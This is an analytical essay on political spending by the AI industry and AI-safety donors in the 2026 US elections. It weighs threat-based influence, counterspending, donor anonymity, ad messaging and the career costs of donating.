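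A fund that scares off many lawmakers by attacking a few gets their votes cheaply. If it spends $20 million to defeat two critics, and 40 other members of Congress then drop their support for a bill, it has paid $500,000 per vote. It can pressure the same members again next year without spending more, as long as they know it still has money.

Whether a member gives in depends on what voters care about. Suppose she thinks that supporting an AI safety bill creates a 10% chance of an attack, and that an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Supporting the bill then lowers her chance of re-election by one point on average. If her voters have never heard of the bill, she has no electoral reason to accept that risk. If their approval of her support would raise her chance by two points, she should vote for the bill despite the threat.

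In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the AI policy writer Daniel Eth describes the strategy's aim as making politicians side with the donors "regardless of what voters want". Scott Alexander describes it similarly. When Leading the Future launched, Eth concluded that the AI industry would achieve "approximate political dominance", as crypto had, unless something changed.

### Threats that cost nothing

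Economists have long wondered why industries give politicians so little when favourable laws are worth so much. American sugar producers gained over $1 billion in 1998 from subsidies and protection against imports, but their political action committees gave only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, propose that a candidate may support an industry partly because it threatens to give money to her opponent. If she complies, the industry doesn't make that contribution, so the threat never appears in campaign records.

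In their example, an interest group offers the stronger of two candidates $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. The table shows how much each candidate would lose by refusing.

| Candidate | If the candidate agrees | If the candidate refuses | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Receives $2,000 | Opponent receives $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Weaker | Opponent receives $2,000 | Opponent receives $10,000 | $8,000 |

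The group spends $2,000 and gets as much support as $20,000 in ordinary donations would buy. The threat is larger relative to the gift when the gift is small. If the group gave the stronger candidate only $500, the threat against her would be 20 times the gift.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on House elections from 1984 to 1990. As the theory predicts, industry groups gave mainly to candidates who were going to win easily, and very rarely to both candidates in the same race. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats in the 2026 general election fits this pattern. But a group that wants to be on good terms with future members of Congress, or to advertise a high success rate, would also back likely winners.

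The data predate super PACs. The law at the time limited how much a group could give a candidate, which also limited how much it could threaten to give. Chamon and Kaplan argue that tighter limits always weaken interest groups for this reason. A super PAC has no such limit, so it can threaten to spend all the money it has.

The theory is hard to test against votes in Congress. Many studies have found no significant link between donations and votes, which could mean that donations have little influence or that lawmakers respond mostly to threats of spending that are never carried out. Researchers can count donations, but they would have to ask lawmakers what they were afraid of, and few would admit to changing a vote out of fear.

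### What crypto's money achieved

Fairshake's biggest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. The network spent more than $40 million to unseat him in 2024, and he lost by less than four points. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate. He might well have lost even without Fairshake's spending, and he would have lost the chairmanship even if he had won, because Republicans gained enough other seats to take the Senate.

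Congress then gave the industry much of what it wanted. In summer 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Eighteen Democrats voted for it in the Senate and 102 in the House. The House also passed the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets that the industry supported, with 78 Democratic votes.

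An earlier vote suggests that Brown's defeat changed fewer minds than this sequence implies. In May 2024, six months before he lost, 71 House Democrats voted for a similar bill on crypto markets, only seven fewer than the 78 who voted for the later one. But Fairshake had raised a large fund and attacked Porter by then, so the threat of its spending could have influenced both votes. Trump had also promised to help the industry, and most Republicans would have followed him without being threatened.

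Crypto's success is therefore good evidence that a well-funded industry can get friendly laws while few voters are paying attention, but weaker evidence that the attack ads were the reason. Politicians who believed the ads were decisive may still have acted on that belief.

### How much ads can change an election

If ads hardly affect elections, lawmakers have less reason to fear them. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Most of these experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television ads. A leaflet in October rarely changes which party people prefer in a general election, because they have usually decided by then.

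In 2022, however, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television ads do win votes, with much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential elections. They studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that saw different amounts of advertising. An attack ad is a greater threat to a little-known House candidate than to a presidential nominee.

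Political advertising probably works best in primaries. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party, and many know little else about them. Kalla and Broockman found signs of larger effects in primaries, though from fewer experiments. Eth also argues that spending has more effect there, particularly the first money a campaign spends on making its candidate known. Most House members hold seats that are safe for their party in November, but a fund that can influence primaries can still threaten them.

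The industry's network still had a poor year. It helped to stop Alex Bores in New York, but the winner wanted much the same AI rules, and its largest bet in a competitive general election race lost. By mid-October it had received no new donations for a full quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A spokesman for Ron Conway, one of its founding donors, said Conway regretted giving it money. The network had also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which gave other Republicans little reason to avoid the subject.

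Hashim and Irwin conclude that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation and that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". If they are right, AI safety donors could have stayed out without losing much. But Leading the Future always faced opposing spending. Rogelberg cites figures from late June showing that safety groups had spent nearly $28 million and groups on the industry's side $22 million. The industry's money may have achieved little because voters disliked AI, because the other side spent more, or because Leading the Future chose its races badly. The 2026 elections can't show how lawmakers would have behaved if only the industry had spent money.

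### Why a smaller fund might be enough

Eth changed his forecast when he learned of Public First. At the time, the group planned to spend $50 million to $100 million, possibly half as much as its opponents. He thought this could be enough to push back successfully, and might even leave supporters of regulation stronger than if neither side had spent money.

A fund that defends lawmakers can weaken a threat without matching it. Suppose the industry threatens a senator with $10 million of attack ads, and a safety group promises her $5 million if that happens. The first ads a voter sees usually matter more than later ones, so her $5 million would probably offset more than half of the attack's effect. If the effect of advertising grew with the square root of the amount spent, the $5 million would offset about 71% of it.

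If the promise deters the industry from attacking, the safety group also keeps its $5 million and can make the same promise to other lawmakers. Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one interest group at a time, so it doesn't cover this contest, but the same reasoning applies. The size of the threat depends on how much worse off a politician would be after refusing, and an ally with money reduces that loss.

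Eth gives several other reasons why the smaller fund might do well:

- **Public opinion.** Most voters want more regulation, so a politician with large donors on both sides has good reason to side with the voters. Being on the industry's list can even help, as Bores tried to show.
- **Sympathy.** Eth thinks many politicians are privately tired of the technology industry and would welcome an alternative to giving in.
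- **Focus.** Leading the Future also has to fight over data centres and energy, while its rival can concentrate on AI safeguards.
- **Surprise.** Politicians always knew that technology companies could spend heavily, and had already taken this into account. They did not expect the other side to have serious money.

Safety groups outspent the industry in Bores's race. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the group wants legislators to know it will support them if they lead on AI regulation.

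They can count on money but may still lose, as Bores did. A cautious legislator might conclude from his loss that leading on AI safety means a year of attacks followed by defeat. She might also notice that he nearly won a seat after starting far behind. Interviews with members who considered sponsoring AI bills after June could show which lesson they took.

### Counterspending and silence

Leicht accepts that political money can help AI safety, but thinks the way donors spent it in 2026 created new opposition. Large, visible donations attract opponents, who raise money by pointing to them. Each side then has a reason to fight in the same districts, because a win for one embarrasses the other. According to Leicht, many early donors felt their money had disappeared into an escalating fight that made consultants rich and advertising expensive.

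Fundraising on both sides fits this description. Axios reported that the organisers of Public First Action attributed their $80 million to a growing backlash against industry spending. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's efforts to pass state AI laws, and that without those efforts, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." Anthropic had not yet given money for political campaigns of this kind. If Kovacevich is right, safety advocates would have had to stop supporting such laws, as well as stay out of elections, to keep the industry out.

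Eth's argument about smaller funds also works against safety donors, because if $5 million can blunt $10 million of industry money, the industry can blunt safety money at the same ratio. Leicht writes that an opponent can derail a campaign "with a fraction of the funds" if it attracts enough attention. Donors who accept this should expect the second $20 million to achieve much less than the first. Eth was less worried about escalation and suggested that Public First might match the industry dollar for dollar.

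Eth and Leicht disagree most about what happens when spending makes AI a prominent issue. Eth welcomes the prominence, arguing that voters who care about AI will punish politicians for siding with the industry. Leicht thinks AI money makes every race it is spent on a race about AI, which frightens politicians away from the subject. He says congressional leaders have encouraged members to take no position on AI, but he names no source.

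Reporting confirms some of this avoidance. Goddard (2026), in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate*, quotes a September Politico article saying that strategists in three of the most competitive House races privately advised Democratic candidates not to talk about AI regulation, for fear that "powerful tech groups" would spend heavily against them. A month earlier, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticised the party for giving almost no direction on AI, but the party could have had many reasons for that.

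The consultants' advice supports the case for a counterweight at least as well as it supports Leicht. They feared an attack on candidates who favoured regulation, which is how the industry's deterrent is supposed to work. If safety donors had stayed out, those candidates would have faced the same threat with nobody offering to help. Leicht could reply that the fight in New York made the threat seem so large. The report does not show which explanation is right, because it does not cover what the consultants would have advised if only one side had been spending.

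Many Democrats talked about AI anyway. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported in February that a growing number were putting AI regulation at the centre of their campaigns. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, and three weeks later he beat his Republican opponent. Hashim and Irwin quote El-Sayed calling the issue "the existential crisis of our time".

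That month, a new safety group called Tomorrow Together also began a $4 million campaign against four Republicans in swing districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that the ads attacked them for voting in 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. In the group's own polls, voters in these districts were more worried about attempts to block state laws than about data centres, and trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by seven to ten points. The group commissioned the polls to plan its campaign, so they may overstate support for its message, but its donors were confident enough to spend $4 million on the campaign.

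This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI money silences politicians in general. Candidates in close races may have become more cautious for a time, while others saw an opportunity. The $4 million campaign also poses a different kind of risk to people who warn about catastrophe, because it used AI safety money to help one party take seats from the other.

Safety groups can frighten their own potential allies too. According to Leicht, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Representative Lori Trahan after she and Representative Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that combined stronger federal oversight of advanced AI with preemption of many state laws. Leicht liked the draft and doubts that it would have passed in any case. But he worries that other politicians with unusual ideas about AI safety will expect "a stern talking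 to and an ad to go with it". A group that punishes compromise may end up with fewer lawmakers willing to propose anything.

### An example of breaking even

The argument over abstaining depends on whether spending helps a law more than lost credibility harms it. A calculation with invented numbers shows what each side has to assume.

Suppose that for each percentage point public belief in the warnings falls, Congress becomes 0.2 points less likely to pass a particular safety law. In the earlier example, the listener's belief fell by eight points after learning that the source of a warning paid for campaigns. If the whole public reacted like that listener, the law's chance of passing would fall by 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 points. To be worthwhile, election spending would have to raise that chance by more than 1.6 points, even ignoring other uses of the money.

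How much the law loses depends heavily on how many people hear about the donations. If only one person in ten hears, the law loses just 0.16 points. If everyone hears and also decides that researchers who gave nothing belong to the same network as the donors, belief could fall by more than 25 points, and the law would lose more than five points.

The benefit of a counterweight depends on how much harm the industry would do without opposition. If the industry's money would lower the law's chance of passing by five percentage points, a counterweight has to undo about a third of that harm (1.6 ÷ 5 = 32%) to break even. If the money would lower the chance by only one point, the counterweight can't break even by defending lawmakers, even if it undoes all of the harm. It would have to gain something else, such as a seat for a legislator who can write good bills and persuade colleagues.

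Defenders of the spending who say that the industry wasted its money in 2026 also imply that there may have been little harm to prevent. They can answer that the industry failed because they opposed it, but then they need evidence that their opposition made the difference.

How long each effect lasts also matters. Suppose donations help pass one law, but the public's distrust lasts long enough to lower the chances of three laws by 1.6 percentage points each. If the laws are equally valuable, the spending has to raise the first law's chances by 4.8 points to make up for this. The benefit could also outlast the distrust, since a member of Congress who wins a safe seat may vote on AI for 20 years, while people forget who paid for the ads.

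Nobody has measured most of these inputs. The 0.2 is a guess. The true value could be close to zero if lawmakers form their own view of the risk, or much higher if they act only under public pressure. The eight points come from an example about one imaginary listener. Estimates of the harm from unopposed industry money rest mainly on crypto, which voters cared about far less than they now care about AI. The share of voters who know about the donations is the easiest input to measure.

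## Does it matter how the money is given and what the ads say?

Donors who decide that election spending is worth the risk still have to choose whether to give openly, whom to support and what their ads should be about. Some supporters of AI safeguards have criticised the choices Public First and its allies made in 2026.

### Hidden donors and hidden contractors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it keeps its own donors secret. Transformer pointed out the contradiction in April 2026, after calculating that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million in anonymous money to its network's super PACs. None of that money came from Anthropic, and Public First Action declined to discuss the donors.

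Filings that Koltai examined just before the election show that the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the super PAC called Public First. The total of $24.3 million is more than four times the April figure. Known gifts from named individuals to the super PACs come to less than $4 million, so anonymous donors seem to have supplied well over 80% of the network's election money.

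Michael Cohen, who gave his $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common. For example, Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) cites a report that at least $26 million behind a group of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit only weeks old. But a watchdog has filed a federal complaint about that nonprofit, and another filed one on 30 November about a new nonprofit in Alaska. CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme* says the Alaskan group apparently acted as a straw donor, which means illegally giving someone else's money in its own name.

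Public First Action had existed for months before the election and runs its own campaigns, so this accusation would be harder to make against it. The weakness of Cohen's defence is that it makes the network sound like any other interest group, when people who warn of a catastrophe need listeners to believe they are more honest than an interest group.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it appears. Transformer acknowledges that secrecy at AI companies could hide dangers to the public, while secrecy about campaign donors hides who is influencing an election. A group can want companies to publish their safety tests without having a view on campaign finance.

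But anonymous giving can also hurt researchers who stay out of elections. When most donors are anonymous, listeners can't credit a researcher for not funding campaigns, and a suspicious listener can imagine that any AI researcher is behind the money.

Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, though not always clearly. According to Transformer, the search company Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on federal elections, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. The network is much more secretive about whom it pays. By May, American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90% of their spending so far that year to one of two Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both companies were formed on the same day in 2025 and listed mail centres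 as their addresses.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that by late October American Mission had paid $17.4 million to one company and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to another. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that these unknown companies can't be providing such a wide range of services, and that federal law requires a super PAC to name the contractors who do the work. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC could not act on the complaint in October because it had too few members for a quorum.

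Leading the Future's filings list who is paying for its ads but not who made them. Public First's filings mostly name a nonprofit, which leaves the original donors hidden. Donors matter far more than contractors to someone deciding whether to trust a message, so secrecy hurts the safety side's credibility more than it hurts Leading the Future's.

Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not name its donors either. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, reposted a WIRED report on Build American AI's campaign to pay social media influencers. One sample script contained the line "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". Many influencers don't say who pays them, so their followers could easily mistake such a line for a personal opinion.

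### Ads that leave out the danger

The AI safety ads that journalists have described rarely mention catastrophe. On the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action launched a campaign supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator then running for governor of Tennessee. The campaign promoted her work on laws to protect children online (Birnbaum, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). Defending Our Values, the network's Republican arm, promoted Pete Ricketts in Nebraska for supporting export controls that keep AI chips away from China.

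Some of the ads don't mention AI. Koltai found such ads for Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat. Like the industry's ads, they portrayed Donald Trump differently depending on the audience.

Brad Carson of Public First argues that voters' worries about the cost of living can't be separated from technology policy, because people wonder whether the economy works for them or only for tech billionaires (Political Bytes' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026)). A super PAC also has an obvious reason to talk about whatever wins votes.

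Mentioning AI may even prompt viewers to ask who paid for the ad. Bot Mutiny reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns for AI regulation, paid for the survey. People often overstate how much one fact would change their vote, but the result suggests that voters could object to the safety side's money too.

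Research on persuasion gives campaigners another reason to avoid messages about extinction. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed a series of experiments on AI messages in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In a trial reported in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read different messages about harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored highest on the researchers' index at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38, and human extinction last at 14. These scores are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

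*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) came to a similar conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children moved them most, and those about existential risk moved them least.

The British trial measured willingness to act, so its result doesn't mean that people disbelieve warnings of extinction. Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still see nothing useful to do about it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. Campaigners who want people to believe the warning therefore have good reason to state it, even if they should talk about rivers and power plants when collecting signatures.

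Lawmakers may also respond differently from the public. A three-person team at ControlAI, a British campaign group, talked openly about catastrophic risk and persuaded more than 100 members of parliament from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. Abdul El-Sayed's win in Michigan suggests that the subject doesn't necessarily make a candidate lose.

An ad about child safety can be truthful, and its donors may care about children as well as extinction. But viewers don't learn why people who expect a catastrophe paid for it. This is awkward for the AI safety community, which, as Transformer notes, prides itself on candour. A journalist who compares the donors' warnings with their ads could conclude that they choose their arguments for effect. Listeners might then suspect that they chose the extinction warning for effect too.

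An ad that never mentions extinction doesn't link the warning to Blackburn or Ricketts, so it gives Democrats who dislike them no new reason to reject the warning. But the omission also means the two politicians' voters haven't asked them to do anything about catastrophic risk.

### The campaign against Lori Trahan's bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that Carson also leads, went further in Massachusetts. It ran ads against a bill that would have done a lot to address catastrophic risk, and according to Leicht, the ads didn't mention this.

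Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes the 269-page draft bill that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote together. It would require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain publicly how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They would also have to hire licensed outside auditors to check their compliance twice a year, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, the bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use the models.

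In its ads, titled "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", ARI asked Trahan's constituents to phone her and sign a petition. The group describes the ads' themes as risks to children and civil rights (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). Leicht says the ads linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

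The campaign began on a Monday and the draft came out that Thursday, although Leicht presents the campaign as a response to the draft. ARI already knew Trahan was working on preemption, which she had announced, but the public couldn't yet compare the ads with the bill's text.

ARI had serious reasons to oppose preemption. Carson argued that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a ceiling, and that states had often acted while Congress was stuck. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, also asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Trahan replied that states would keep their powers over discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. If she is right, the ads exaggerated what people in Massachusetts would lose.

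The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, opposed preemption. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said that this did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. He was speaking to a reporter and had more room than a 30-second ad allows, but an ad could still have said that Trahan's bill took the danger seriously and should drop preemption.

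The campaign is more likely to have damaged trust among lawmakers than among voters. If a member of Congress writes rules against a catastrophe, and a group that wants such rules then links her bill to dead children, she has reason to doubt that the group will deal honestly with her. The damage seems to have been limited, since Trahan and Obernolte are also behind the FRONTIER Act. Leicht admits to some bias in favour of the June draft, and nobody has reported how other members reacted to the ads.

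### Candidates with little record on catastrophic risk

Public First also faced criticism for its choice of candidates. In a comment under Transformer's article, the newsletter One Thousand Means accused the network of "funding MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. It also complained that spending in bitter Democratic primaries turned potential allies on the left against the cause.

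Blackburn has a real record on children and Ricketts has one on chips, but these records don't show that either senator accepts warnings of AI catastrophe. Many politicians support export controls because they see China as a military rival. A sceptic could infer that the donors were buying goodwill from likely winners.

A group that needs Republican votes can reply that it would have few Republicans to support if they had to agree with it about extinction. Chip controls could also slow the spread of dangerous systems, whatever a senator's reasons for backing the controls. This argument works better for Ricketts than for De La Cruz, whose ad gave voters no sign of any position on AI.

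Public First could make its choices easier to judge by publishing what each candidate had promised on AI before receiving support. Researchers could then check the promises against votes in the next Congress. Publishing the list might embarrass the network if candidates had made few promises.

### Other ways to give

The table compares six alternatives to anonymous super PAC money.

| Way of giving | Main benefit | Main cost |
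|---|---|---|
| Donors give under their own names | The public can tell who gave and who didn't | Critics can single out individuals |
| Hard money | Donors aren't responsible for super PACs' attack ads | Low limits on each gift |
| Gifts barred from election use | The donor can deny funding candidates | Outsiders may overlook the restriction |
| Researchers don't donate | They keep their distance from both parties | Candidates who favour safeguards lose money |
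| Donors support both parties | Neither party has the cause to itself | Each side can resent gifts to the other |
| Donors use many independent groups | Candidates can choose supporters who suit them | The groups may contradict each other |

The experiments on ad sponsors suggest that disclosing its donors hurts a group less with viewers than news that it keeps them secret. The law allows Public First Action to publish its donors' names if they agree. Some donors would probably stop giving if it did, but nobody outside the group knows how many.

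Hard money is donated directly to candidates, who decide how to spend it, and the donors' names appear next to the candidates' in public records. Contribution limits make large sums hard to reach, so matching Cohen's $500,000 would take 72 people, each giving one candidate the usual maximum. A reader commenting on a Transformer article about hard money compared $880,000 of such donations with the $25 million that super PACs had spent on AI-related races. By those figures, a dollar of hard money would have to be 28 times as effective as a dollar of super PAC money to have the same influence. It may be more effective, since candidates generally pay less than outside groups for television time, but hardly by that much.

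**Restricted gifts.** Anthropic's experience suggests that a restriction protects a donor's reputation only among people who follow the details.

**Giving to both parties.** The Public First network's transfers lean towards Democrats. Including money passed on by its bipartisan super PAC, Jobs and Democracy received about $19.4 million and Defending Our Values $8.2 million, a roughly 70–30 split. In July, Public First Action announced a separate $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. This could do more than donations to keep the parties from dividing over AI, because it tries to persuade conservatives about AI itself. Supporting candidates in both parties means paying for ads that contradict each other about Trump, and reporters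 such as Koltai will compare them.

Leicht expects employees of AI companies to give far more once they can sell their shares, and worries that a few organisations will receive most of the money. Those few won't suit every politician. A conservative candidate may want to hear about AI risk but refuse money from a donor with Democratic roots, while a left-wing populist may refuse anyone connected to an AI company. Leicht would like there to be many independent groups, so that each politician can find one to work with. Some groups might want a pause in AI development, and others might combine strict rules for the most powerful models with a free market for everything else.

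People who favour one large organisation answer that it can choose a strategy and put all its money behind it. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation and doubt that any Democrat can win against labour unions and child safety groups, so they think safety donors should join that coalition. Leicht thinks they overrate what additional money can buy, since $19 million did not win Bores a seat.

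Leicht's plan is untested and could make suspicion worse. If 20 groups with different names turn out to depend on donations from the same few hundred employees of AI companies, critics who already see the field as one network will treat the variety as a disguise. The groups would need to publish their donors to make their independence believable. Leicht also accepts that they would sometimes oppose each other in Congress, which could confuse lawmakers about what AI safety experts want.

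### Donors who may later advise the government

Researchers who don't donate can still work for an administration of either party, an option that donors can lose. People do look up who has donated. In a discussion of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, one commenter admitted to checking where individuals had donated, though not when hiring.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay from October 2025, estimates these costs from conversations with experts and people who had gone through government hiring. The author thinks that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats cuts a candidate's chance of becoming a civil servant under the Trump administration by about a fifth, for example from 10% to about 8%. Officials cannot legally consider donations when filling these jobs.

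Donations do more career damage to the roughly 4,000 political appointees who help a president carry out his agenda, because the White House screens them for loyalty. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* gives a secondhand account of someone who missed a fairly important post because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier, and reports similar stories about gifts of less than $10. These are anecdotes, and a rejected applicant may not know the real reason, but they suggest that a tiny donation can do much of the career damage of a large one while barely helping the candidate.

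Giving to both parties doesn't solve an individual donor's problem. The essay's author thinks someone who has donated to the wrong party would need to give about five times as much to the other, and have a convincing story about a change of heart. A person who gave Democrats $2,000 would have to give Republicans about $10,000, and even that might not work.

The author therefore recommends that people unusually well suited to government work, and anyone who wants to be a nonpartisan public intellectual, hold back from donating, while most technical researchers can donate. The author expects the government to need only one to five very senior AI safety experts, so a general ban on donations would deprive candidates of a lot of money to protect a few careers. Stein-Perlman (2025), who reposted the essay, thinks the benefits of large donations strongly outweigh the personal drawbacks for almost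 everyone.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay rejected the advice to be cautious. The commenter suggested that officials who screen applicants should stop punishing honesty, and urged people to donate as they wish and defend their views openly. This approach fits a movement that values candour, but an individual who takes it bears the consequences alone.

The harm to donors' careers also helps explain why some might prefer a nonprofit that keeps their names secret. An anonymous gift protects the donor's chance of advising a future administration, while the network takes the criticism for hiding its donors. If a leak later revealed the names, an adviser who had seemed neutral would look much worse than one who had donated openly.

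Except at organisations that worked directly with the government, the essay's author knew of no case in which a person's donations had changed how the public saw an organisation they ran. The author wrote this before Anthropic's staff became known for funding super PACs. The author also thought that a public connection to AI safety or effective altruism might already be a bigger obstacle to a government job than party affiliation, so some researchers who never donate may also be turned away.
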